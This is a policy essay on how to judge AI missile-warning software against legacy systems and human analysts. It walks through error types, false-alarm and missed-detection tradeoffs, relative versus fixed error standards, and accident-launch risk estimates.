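# Judging AI Missile Warning Against Legacy Systems and Human Analysts

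## How missile warning works and what counts as an error

Missile warning means detecting missile launches with satellites and radars and quickly reporting them to the people who may have to respond. The United States provides two kinds. Theatre warning goes to forces and allies in a region, who may have only minutes to reach a bunker. Strategic warning goes to the president and the Canadian government, among others, and concerns an attack on North America, possibly a nuclear one. For decades, software has sorted the sensor signals and military crews have reviewed its output. Engineers are now adding machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The Space Force, which runs the warning satellites, therefore has to decide how good this software must be. Most of the public evidence on the subject is American, and much of it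 is old, redacted or both.

Strategic Instruction 534-16 gives a detailed public description of the procedures. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued it in September 2011, and the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request. Hayes (2026) examines it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. He cautions that Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction and modernised the computers behind it, though he thinks the basic design still holds. The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres.

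### From a heat signal to a command centre

A burning rocket motor gives off strong infrared light. The satellites that detect it belong mainly to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose last satellite entered service in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*. The U.S. Space Force's *2nd Space Warning Squadron* describes two sensors in the system's infrared payload: a scanner that sweeps the Earth around the clock for strategic warning, and a "step-starer" that can point quickly at a chosen region, mostly for theatre warning. The satellites don't interpret what they detect. "All it really does is collect IR photons," the squadron's commander, Lt. Col. Brandon Davenport, said of the system in C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021).

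People have work to do before anything launches. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, operators at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado planned where to point the staring sensors. The sensors had the region covered when Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq four days later.

Software on the ground then separates launches from other hot or bright sources. Strategic Command lists the aurora, solar glare and interference as examples of background noise. The satellites also detect aircraft afterburners and wildfires, and civilian agencies use them to study the fires. Comparing detections with known missiles is an old technique. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a series of false alerts, described satellite data being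 checked against the recorded infrared signatures of Soviet missiles.

The software links successive detections into a track, a series that may come from one moving object. When two satellites view the same plume from different angles, the software can also locate the object in three dimensions. Strategic Command calls this stereo coverage, and under the 2011 instruction an area gets the top rating for theatre warning only if all of it has stereo coverage. A track formed from something that is not a missile is a false track. Engineers were working on false tracks long before the current interest in AI. In *False track discrimination in a 3D signal/track processor*, Attili, Fries and colleagues (1996) presented a way to remove those caused by background clutter without raising the detection threshold.

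Machine learning can be added between the tracking software and the crew. A filter scores each track by how closely it resembles a real missile. The contractor Northrop Grumman has been developing one for SBIRS that flags doubtful tracks and leaves the decision to the operator, a company director told Defense News. A classifier estimates what kind of object each track represents. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*, a research project on infrared satellite data, combines a classifier with a false-data filter and a tool for comparing new tracks with past ones. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, mentions that machine learning can also search sensor readings for odd patterns that point to faulty equipment.

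The warning crew reviews what the software shows and decides whether to release a report. At Buckley about 25 people work on the floor, most of them enlisted. During the Iranian attack of January 2020 the missiles were in the air for about six minutes. The crew could tell what class of missile it was and where it was heading, and the mission commander, 1st Lt. Mariano Long, told C4ISRNET that they tried to be as correct as possible but above all fast. They used less than half the time the rules allowed for the report. In peacetime an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice, to prevent accidental reports. In a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. The crew also telephones the warning to two centres, one of them the Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain.

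The route a report takes next depends on the type of missile. Theatre reports go straight to regional commands by data message and voice conference, while the Missile Warning Center determines whether the event was real and passes on its finding. Short-range missiles leave little time for checking, so theatre commanders adopted a policy they call "assured" warning, in which they take the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Strategic reports travel over a separate network, under rules that allow very little error.

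Strategic warning also requires a second kind of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself. Confirming an attack with both is called dual phenomenology. It helps rule out false alarms because glare that resembles a rocket plume in the infrared will not return a radar echo. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Operations Command directive to the units that run the sensors, states that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Waiting for radar confirmation leaves less time to respond. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, puts radar detection at 10 to 15 minutes after launch, and an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive.

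The commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns both governments of attack, is responsible for assessment. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate sensor data. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. The National Event and National Threat conferences in the 2011 instruction look like their successors.

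Accounts differ on when a second sensor is required. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In 1980, however, any ambiguous data was enough for the command posts to begin conferring. Either practice has changed since, or "alert" in the newer account refers to a later stage than the first conference.

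Software already matches satellite detections with radar tracks, a process known as fusion. Saltini and colleagues expect machine learning to do this faster and with more kinds of data, though they infer much of this from official statements because the details are classified. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since sought something similar, inviting companies in September to propose software that combines radar, video, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software should issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving the data, and those alerts may go to an analyst or directly into an automated process. A mistake in fusion would affect what commanders take to be confirmed, whereas a mistake in a track filter would affect what the crew looks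 at.

### Four kinds of error

In its procedures for theatre warning, Strategic Command named four things that can go wrong with a report. Hayes quotes the definitions.

- A false report is a released missile report for an event that did not occur or did not meet the release criteria. The unit must cancel it immediately, by data message and by voice.
- A mission failure is a missile event that met the release criteria but that no operator released.
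- A double release happens when one unit reports a single real missile under two track numbers.
- Event mistyping is a wrong category in the final report, for instance a theatre missile entered as a "Combined Early Warning" event. The government blacked out the other examples.

These definitions come from the theatre side, so they should not be read as the rules for nuclear warning, and newer ones may have replaced them. They are still useful for thinking about how to test AI because they are more specific than the everyday phrase "false alarm".

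A report of a real missile also counts as false if the missile falls outside the release criteria, so a tester needs the criteria as well as a record of what flew. Under this scheme, false tracks that the crew recognises and dismisses count as workload rather than errors, even if there are thousands of them.

The wording on mission failure raises a harder problem. Suppose a machine-learning filter removed the track of a real missile before anyone on the crew saw it. The event met the criteria and no operator released it, so it would count as a mission failure, and on paper it would look the same as a lapse of attention. A tester who wanted to know whether the software or the crew had failed would have to keep the discarded tracks and go through them. (This is less of a worry with a filter that only flags tracks, as Northrop Grumman describes its own, although an operator may glance at a flagged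 track and move on.)

Double release and mistyping do not fit into a simple count of false alarms and misses, but they can still do harm. A double release could make an attack look larger than it is, and Strategic Command wrote that correct typing matters because it prompts actions at the operational and strategic levels.

### The trade between false alarms and missed detections

A detector typically gives each signal a score and compares the score with a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the detector misses fewer missiles but mistakes glare and fire for missiles more often. If they raise it, the reverse happens. The chosen setting is called the operating point, and it determines both the false alarm rate and the missed-detection rate.

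In an invented example of this effect, the same software runs at three thresholds on 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are missiles and 9,900 are not.

| Threshold | Missiles shown to crew | Missiles missed | False tracks shown to crew | False share of what the crew sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 95% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 495 | 84% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 99 | 55% |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one cuts false tracks by three quarters, but the software misses four more missiles. A company could truthfully advertise the drop in false tracks even though the software had not improved. Better software would show the crew 495 false tracks and still miss only one missile. A fair comparison therefore has to hold one error rate steady while measuring the other, or give both rates at several settings.

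Strategic Command acknowledged in its 2011 instruction that, in each of the three warning roles, how well the system performs is related to how many anomalous reports it produces. The relationship is "adjustable", but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hart and Goldwater had called the same balance a continuing problem three decades earlier. John Stengel, the Northrop Grumman director, told Defense News that more sensitive satellites bring more false tracks, so they do not remove the tradeoff either.

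The right alert threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how much time there is. Theatre commanders can tolerate a needless run to the bunkers, so a low threshold suits them. The choice is harder for strategic warning, because a missed attack and a false alarm could both be catastrophic. Waiting for radar data partly eases this problem.

### Where to count a false alarm

The invented example has two false alarm rates at the low threshold. The software lets through 1,980 of the 9,900 false tracks, or 20%, while 95% of the tracks the crew sees are false. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A third figure, the crew's pass-through rate, is the share of the false tracks it sees that it wrongly releases as reports. If that rate were one in a thousand, the crew would issue about two false reports from the 1,980 false tracks.

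Published figures can easily confuse false tracks with false warnings. *Inaugural Fight Tonight winning innovation project*, from Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its equipment, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those false alarms are false tracks, which crews mostly dismiss, so the ratio does not mean that the United States issues 1,200 false warnings for each true one. Even the track counts are hard to reconcile. The two numbers imply five or six real events a month, whereas Davenport spoke of about 1,000 missiles in 2020, or more than 80 a month. One "event" may cover a whole salvo, or the figures may come from different points in the processing. An Air Force colonel quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine around 2016 used another unit, citing over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events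 of interest" in a typical year.

Conferences are far rarer. Hart and Goldwater reported that in 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only two threat assessment conferences followed that year, with two more in the first half of 1980, and there had never been a missile attack conference. An analyst could put the number of false alarms in 1979 at 78, two or none, depending on which type of conference counts as one.

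The causes of those four threat assessment conferences lay at quite different points in the chain:

- In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false launch and impact report. This was a false track in the ordinary sense.
- In November 1979 someone inadvertently fed simulated attack data into the NORAD computers.
- In March 1980 the Soviet Union really did launch four submarine missiles, as part of troop training. The projected "fan" of one of them took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memorandum, recorded. The detection was correct and only the projected threat was wrong.
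- In June 1980 a faulty circuit in a communications device put random 2s where the messages to other command posts should have had zeros. The displays that came directly from the sensors showed nothing. By the time the duty officer convened the conference, the command posts already thought the data false, and he used it to close the matter.

A perfect filter on tracks could have prevented at most one of the four conferences, the one in October 1979. A radar produced the track behind that conference, so a filter on infrared data would have prevented none of the four. Software can therefore greatly reduce the number of false tracks without reducing the number of false alarms at the top of the chain. Anyone who claims that AI has a lower false alarm rate than the software or the crew has to say which stage the rate applies to and give the missed detections at that stage.

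Judging AI missile warning also requires choosing between a relative and an absolute standard. In its September 2026 request, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for significant gains in speed and accuracy "compared to existing baseline systems". A baseline is the measured performance of the system or crew already in place. A relative standard requires only that a new system match or beat that baseline, while an absolute standard sets a fixed limit on error, whatever the old system's record. If the old system issues ten false reports a year and the new one issues five, the new one meets the relative standard but fails an absolute limit of one a year.

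## The argument that AI need only beat the system it replaces

The relative standard requires a new system to perform at least as well as the one it replaces. "At least as well" can mean three things, each stricter than the last.

- Better on average: the new system does less harm in total, once the tester has given each kind of error a weight and added them up. It may get worse on one error if it improves enough on the other.
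- No worse on either error: the new system misses no larger a share of the missiles, and also raises no more false alarms.
- No worse on any class of event: the new system matches the old one on every kind of missile and every kind of false source taken separately, such as short-range missiles, submarine-launched missiles, wildfires and solar glare.

A system can pass the second version and fail the third. In an invented case, 90 of 100 missiles are short-range and 10 are launched from submarines. The old system misses five short-range missiles and no submarine-launched ones. The new system misses one short-range missile and three submarine-launched ones. It misses four missiles in total instead of five, so if it also raises no more false alarms, it is no worse on either type of error. But it misses three of the 10 missiles most likely to be nuclear.

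If the new system must do at least as well as the old one on every class of event, a tester can keep splitting the classes until it does worse on one, perhaps by chance. A system that is much better overall could then fail because of a handful of events. It seems more sensible to name a few classes before the test, the ones where a miss or a false alarm would do the most damage, and to allow no loss on those.

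### Two detectors and no winner

In another invented example, a tester runs the legacy software and a proposed replacement on the same 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are missiles, and tries each system at two thresholds.

| Software and setting | Missiles missed | False tracks shown to crew |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy, as the crew now uses it | 2 | 600 |
| Legacy, higher threshold | 5 | 350 |
| New, as the company supplies it | 5 | 200 |
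| New, lower threshold | 2 | 900 |

As supplied, the new software makes 205 errors and the legacy software, in its current setting, makes 602, but these totals give a missed missile the same weight as a false track. The new software produces 400 fewer false tracks and misses three more missiles, or about 133 fewer false tracks for each additional missed missile. Switching therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed missile is less than about 133 times as bad as a false track.

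Comparing the systems at the same number of missed missiles doesn't settle which is better, because the result depends on the number chosen. If both miss two missiles, the legacy software shows fewer false tracks, but if both miss five, the new software does. The comparison also depends on how many missiles are among the tracks. With only 10 missiles, the systems break even when one missed missile is judged as bad as about 1,300 false tracks. With 1,000 missiles, as in a very large attack, and the same error rates, that figure falls to about 13. The same software could therefore be the better choice in wartime and the worse one in peacetime, or the reverse, even if people's judgment of how bad each error is stays the same.

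Governments seem to weigh false alarms and missed attacks differently. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, because they fear a surprise strike that would destroy their nuclear forces. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, which found that they focused mainly on avoiding false negatives, or missed attacks. Both accounts rely on the same article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so they amount to one piece of evidence. If the article is right, American and Chinese officials could look at the same test results and disagree about which detector was better.

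### The argument and its precedents

The case for the relative standard has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some system has to watch for missiles.
2. The present system already carries a risk of false reports and missed attacks.
3. The new system carries a smaller risk.
4. Refusing the new system would keep the larger risk.
5. So the government should deploy the new system.

French transport law has a rule of this kind. A decree of May 2003 required any new urban guided transport system, such as a metro or tramway, and any change to an existing one, to be at least equivalent in overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties. STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, calls the rule GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". Because it concerns overall safety, the rule resembles the better-on-average version, in which a gain on one hazard can offset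 a loss on another. The French government has since extended it to automated road vehicles that carry passengers or goods, as STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, made a similar case for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in any of the long-term conditions they explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

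The roboticist Ronald Arkin applied the idea to war. He argued that armed robots need not be perfect, and would be an improvement if they obeyed the laws of war more reliably than human soldiers do. His critics disputed whether robots could do this, but he at least had evidence about human soldiers, from Army survey data on how American troops in Iraq viewed and treated civilians.

In missile warning, the clearest official example of this argument is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for fusion software from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The request lists improvement over "existing baseline systems" among its "differentiators", the features that would set one bid above another, but not among its requirements. Those include a five-second limit on delay and a ban on known security flaws rated critical or high. The request sets no limit on false alarms or misses.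 It also doesn't name the baseline systems or explain whether "accuracy" means fewer false alarms, fewer misses or both.

Companies will demonstrate their software in an unclassified setting, so a comparison with the real warning system's record would probably have to come later. That comparison remains possible because the unit requires bidders to give the government enough documentation to evaluate their models and their training and test data.

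Several writers expect AI to do better than present systems, which would supply the third premise. Horowitz and colleagues argue that more advanced automation could reduce false alarms and help operators cope with growing amounts of data. They also call many of these benefits speculative, and for most of their paper "automated" means older software that follows hand-written rules. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the optimistic view, which is that AI would provide earlier and more accurate warning and so give leaders time to think. Hays, a space-policy specialist (not the Hayes who analysed the 2011 instruction), writes in *On the Precipice* (2026) that the military is already exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that AI could buy leaders time, but could also add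 false positives of its own. None of these four sources includes a measured comparison with a working warning system.

### Is the old system the only alternative?

Few people would dispute that some system must watch for missiles, since a base under theatre attack needs its few minutes of warning. But it does not follow that a government must choose between the old system and the new one. It could improve the legacy software without machine learning, or add operators. It could also run the new software in shadow mode, on live data but without any effect on operations, until it had better evidence.

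A government could also reduce its dependence on warning. If its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, its leaders would have less need to decide within minutes, and false alarms and missed attacks would both do less harm. Horowitz and colleagues make part of this point when they argue that a missed attack does less harm to a country with secure forces. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends evaluating AI risks within a nation's broader nuclear posture. That kind of evaluation would include ways to reduce dependence on warning, which a comparison of two pieces of software leaves out.

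### Did anyone accept the present risk?

The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 show that the present system carries some risk, although little public information exists about how large that risk is today. Meeting the relative standard is not enough to show that a new system is acceptable, because the standard takes its limit from the present system. Someone should first have decided that the present system's errors were tolerable.

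In theatre warning, commanders arguably accepted extra false reports when they adopted "assured" warning. The same argument is harder to make for strategic warning, because officials could hardly have weighed the circuit fault of June 1980 in advance.

Under European railway law (Regulation 402/2013), an assessor may justify a change by comparing it with an existing "reference system", but only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still win approval today. It must also have similar functions and operate under similar conditions. Nobody has published a finding that the existing American missile warning system meets criteria like these.

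A defender of the relative standard can reply that if the old system's risk was never acceptable, that is a reason to replace it sooner, and that rejecting an improvement because it is imperfect would leave everyone worse off. I think this is a good argument for switching, but it doesn't show that the new system is safe enough. A government that accepted it could still owe the public a much better system than either. Horowitz and colleagues observe that the potentially cataclysmic consequences of nuclear war make it difficult to estimate "how safe is safe enough". Much of the relative standard's appeal is that testers can apply it without making that estimate.

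### Does the AI replace the old system or sit on top of it?

The third premise compares the two systems as if AI would replace the old one. Much of the AI now on offer would instead be added to the old system, and the calculation changes depending on how the two are combined.

A filter that discards doubtful tracks before the crew sees them cannot recover a missile that the legacy software never tracked. If the legacy software misses 2% of missiles and the filter wrongly discards 1% of the remaining 98%, the two together miss 2.98%. Any reduction in misses would have to come from the crew, who might notice more with fewer false tracks in front of them.

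Running a second detector alongside the old one, with either able to alert the crew, has the opposite effect. In the table above, the legacy software misses 2% of missiles and the new software misses 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one missile in a thousand (0.02 × 0.05). The crew would see between 600 and 800 false tracks, depending on how many the two had in common. Adding the new software could therefore greatly reduce the number of missed missiles, even though it misses more than the legacy system does. The real gain would be smaller, because two programs that read the same satellite data tend to miss the same missiles.

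A fair test compares the whole warning system, including its crew, before and after the change. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which people using a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed it against their own training. They also cite research showing that, after a mistake, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. A crew might rely too heavily on software that beat the old system in testing, or might stop using it after a single mistake.

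The Defense Innovation Unit's software would sit on top of the existing government data pipelines and mission systems it has to work with, and it would inherit any faults in the data they supply. Hays warns that AI could propagate false positives when allies share warning data. In *Is it safe enough*, a paper on railway risk, van Veen (2017) argues that an assessor must identify all conceivable risks, including those from interactions across the whole system, before asking whether a risk is acceptable. A comparison of error rates on past tracks would miss many of those interactions.

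It would also miss an enemy who sets out to fool the software. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that before anyone could trust AI with nuclear decisions, it would have to be more capable than people and extremely hard to manipulate. The commentary concerns launch decisions, which call for more caution than warning does, but an attacker also has an obvious motive to deceive a warning system. Supporters of the relative standard could treat deception as one more class of event on which the new system must do no worse than the old one. Testers would then need realistic examples of tricks that no enemy has yet used.

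### What does waiting cost?

The fourth premise is strongest where errors are frequent and the new system's advantage is well established. Road deaths meet both conditions in RAND's model. People die in crashes every day, so each year of delay means deaths that earlier use could have prevented. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (Kalra and Groves) compares 500 scenarios, and early use helps partly because cars on the road sooner can "improve quicker" through driving.

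Engineers can do much of the work of improving missile warning software before crews rely on it, by studying the mistakes it makes in shadow mode. But shadow mode can't show how crews behave when they do rely on the software, so there is still some argument for early use.

The harm from delaying new software also differs between theatre and strategic warning. Theatre crews see many launches, and a late or missed report can kill people at a base that day, which makes the comparison with cars reasonable. Serious strategic false alarms are rare, but one could contribute to a nuclear war. A model that adds up expected deaths under hundreds of scenarios is poorly suited to an event whose probability nobody knows and whose death toll would far exceed all the others. If the new software's advantage is small or uncertain, strategic warning would lose little from a year in shadow mode, which may prevent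 a bad mistake.

### Drift over successive replacements

No test can prove that two systems perform exactly alike, so a rule of "no worse" normally comes with a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the baseline that evaluators agree in advance to tolerate. Even with a small margin, these shortfalls can add up if each new system becomes the baseline for the next.

Suppose a replacement passes if it issues at most 10% more false reports than the system it replaces, and the legacy system issues 100 over some period. The first replacement can issue 110 and pass. The second is compared with the first, so it can issue 121, and the next three can issue about 133, 146 and 161. The fifth replacement can therefore issue 61% more false reports than the legacy system, even though every replacement passed its test. In general, if each replacement may be worse by a fraction *d*, the error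 rate after *n* replacements can reach (1 + *d*)ⁿ times the original.

Replacing a satellite system five times would take decades, but software changes much faster. The Defense Innovation Unit wants components that engineers can upgrade independently, and it favours bidders who can retrain their models in operation. If engineers retrained a model every three months, they would replace it five times in 15 months and 20 times in five years. If each version had only to match the one before to within 2%, the system could be 49% worse after 20 replacements.

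This is the worst case. Engineers usually try to improve their software, and the next version may make up a loss in the last. The danger is greatest when a new version offers some other benefit, such as speed or lower staffing, that tempts a buyer to use up the margin. A request that sets a firm limit on delay but none on errors creates some of that temptation. The better-on-average version of the standard can also let performance decline, because missed detections can rise for years while falling false alarms hide the change.

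The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original system instead of its immediate predecessor, which caps the total loss at 10%. The tester would have to keep the original software running or keep a library of old events to test against, and both become less useful as satellites and missiles change. This remedy also turns the original system's error rate into a fixed limit, set by whatever the old system happened to achieve. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan have proposed choosing the limit deliberately.

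## The argument for a fixed limit on error

An absolute standard could set a fixed limit on the detector's errors. A government might decide that warning software may miss no more than one missile in 100 and show the crew no more than 500 false tracks a month. The standard could instead limit the chance of an accidental nuclear launch, in which case it would cover the whole chain of sensors, software, crews and leaders that could produce one.

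A good detector does not guarantee a safe chain, because the harm from a false warning also depends on a country's nuclear forces. Lin gives the example of missiles in fixed silos, which a government may plan to launch on warning, before an attack can destroy them. If the government scrapped those missiles, a false warning would be less dangerous, even with the same detector. Unlike a limit on the detector's errors, a limit on accidental launch takes account of that change.

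However, a country could get much closer to meeting a limit on accidental launch by switching off its warning satellites, since software that reports nothing cannot raise a false alarm. A limit on accidental launch therefore needs to be paired with some limit on missed attacks.

### One in ten million

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The limit would apply to the whole chain. Analysts would estimate the probability for each country's particular mix of AI and other systems, so a country still using floppy disks would face the same limit as one using the newest AI models.

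In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan reply that errors can spread undetected through a complex system whether or not people remain in the loop, and that such a promise does not keep the risk below any particular level. Lin describes an extreme case in which a fully automated chain processes the sensor data and gives the president a high-confidence recommendation. A human would technically remain in the loop, but the president would have no other information to go on.

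The proposal borrows from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first required redundant safety features against certain foreseen accidents, without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated those likelihoods, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took the method further after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 it had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In the commission's example of this kind of rule, a regulator requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the skydiver choose between a ripcord and an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think the approach suits AI because countries will use the technology in different ways and it will develop new kinds of failure faster than anyone can write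 rules against them.

Saltini and Pan's example limit is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but they do not derive it from anything. The risk also adds up across countries. If all nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the limit, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year, or 1 in 11,000 over a century. They acknowledge that even the lowest achievable probability might be an unacceptable risk to humanity.

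### Working through an event tree

Saltini and Pan would use an event tree to find out whether a system meets the limit. Analysts start with an error, such as software "hallucinating" a threat, and follow it through each safeguard, multiplying by the probability that the safeguard fails. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Frequency or probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The software reports a threat that does not exist | 0.1 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
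| Redundant systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| The crew fails to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 a year |

Two independent safeguards that each work 99% of the time would both fail 1 time in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit. A third safeguard of the same quality would bring the rate down to 1 in 1 million, which is at the limit but not below it.

A real chain has more safeguards than this one, because the NORAD commander, the telephone conferences and the president all come after the crew. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026), the United States also kept the command that assessed attacks separate from the command that would have carried out the response, partly to reduce the risk of an accidental launch. But the ceiling covers every kind of initiating event added together.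 If there were ten kinds, each could use only a tenth of the allowance on average.

The probabilities also depend on what caused the false threat. Lin argues that an AI asked to combine all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic exercise tape imitates every sensor. If one in ten of the hypothetical false threats were of this kind, and the redundant systems caught none of them, these alone would reach the end of the tree at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the total in the table. The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which may not be true.

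Even with rough numbers, the tree can show when a better detector makes the chain more dangerous. Suppose new software halves the false threats to 0.05 a year, but the crew comes to trust it and misses 1 in 20 of them instead of 1 in 100. The total rises to 1 in 40,000 a year, two and a half times what it was, even though a test of the detector alone would have recorded an improvement.

### Cars, theatres and nuclear war

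In a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on its autonomous weapons policy, argued that nuclear command and control needs "zero tolerance for failures". He pointed out that self-driving cars have abundant data to learn from and still drive into parked vehicles and concrete barriers. He said that such an error rate might be tolerable when the worst outcome is a car crash, or even an airstrike on the wrong target.

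Nobody can meet that requirement literally. No setting of a detector eliminates false alarms, so a limit of zero would rule out the present system along with any AI. Scharre's point is stronger as a claim that the tolerable error rate should fall as the harm rises, but that doesn't settle how far it should fall. If an accidental launch killed 100 million people, a probability of 1 in 10 million a year would amount to an average of ten deaths a year. A supporter of the ceiling has to argue that average deaths per year are the wrong measure for a catastrophe from which the survivors might never recover.

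Scharre also argues that AI copes badly with situations unlike its training data, and nobody has training data for a nuclear war. He fears that a system could predict well for years in peacetime, lull its operators into trusting it, and then fail in a crisis. This concern applies fully to software that judges whether a pattern of launches is an attack, but less to software that only detects rocket plumes, since the satellites record hundreds of real launches a year.

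His opponent in the debate was Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official. She argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves less time to decide what to do. Faster software would give leaders that time back. Her argument fits into the event tree, because leaders with more time should be more likely to catch a false warning. But someone would have to show that the time gained outweighs any errors the software adds.

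The harm from errors also differs between strategic and theatre warning, so each needs its own limit. Hayes quotes Strategic Command's 2011 instruction that "there is little room for error" in strategic warning, which must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Under the theatre policy of "assured" warning, a limit could reasonably allow several false reports a year but be much stricter about missed missiles.

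The same satellites and control station feed both strategic and theatre warning, so a machine-learning filter in the shared part would have to meet the stricter limit for each kind of error, or run at two operating points with a separate output for each user. Hayes also worries that a theatre event could escalate within minutes through a warning system that is now run centrally. If it did, the looser theatre limit would affect strategic risk too.

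### Can anyone prove a rate that low?

An accident limit as low as 1 in 10 million a year cannot be proved directly from a system's operating record. If a system's true accident rate is *p* a year, the chance that it runs for *n* years without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which takes about 3/*p* accident-free years. For this limit, that is about 30 million years. Nine countries running one system each would take more than three million years to accumulate that much operation.

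The reply is that nobody proves a reactor safe this way either. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this approach, which includes methods such as event trees, can estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet happened by studying the steps that would lead to them. Many of those steps can be tested. By the same formula, if a safeguard caught every one of about 300 simulated false threats, that would be enough to show that it fails less than once in 100 times.

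But the total is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Nobody can put a president through 300 realistic trials, and a crew that knows it is in an exercise may behave differently. If four figures multiplied together in a tree were each too low by a factor of three, the result would be too low by a factor of 81. Hellman sees significant obstacles to transferring the method from engineering to nuclear deterrence. Saltini and Pan concede that the method is weak on human and organisational failings, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has therefore kept its older practice of layering redundant safeguards.

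They add that even if countries cannot quantify the risk with confidence, the attempt will have shown that promises of human control are inadequate. That is a good reason to attempt the estimate, but it does not help an official who has to decide this year whether a given piece of software passes.

Lin doubts that a single number can do the job at all. He lists six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky:

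- The stakes are low.
- Commercial firms are pursuing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Evaluators can check the output against a clear truth.
- Users can carry on without the AI if it fails.
- Some mechanism can limit the worst consequences.

Lin holds that the six conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should consider how many an application meets. A filter that only flags doubtful tracks would do fairly well, because the crew can ignore it and often establish later whether a missile flew. Software that tells a commander whether an attack is under way would do badly on stakes and time. The list is useful for ranking applications, but a use of AI could meet four of the six conditions and still be too dangerous. To judge whether it is, a government needs some limit, even if it can only roughly estimate where a system stands relative to that limit.

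### When the present system fails the limit

The legacy system might also fail to meet the limit. Saltini and Pan's limit covers configurations without AI, so a failure would count equally against a legacy system or a new one. In practice, the legacy system would have to keep running in the meantime. If the limit only kept out new software, it would protect whatever was already in place.

Suppose the legacy chain carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a new chain with AI carries the 1 in 100,000 worked out above. An official who applied the limit strictly would reject the new chain and keep one that is ten times as dangerous. This is the strongest objection to the absolute standard because it rests on the same concern for safety that motivates the limit.

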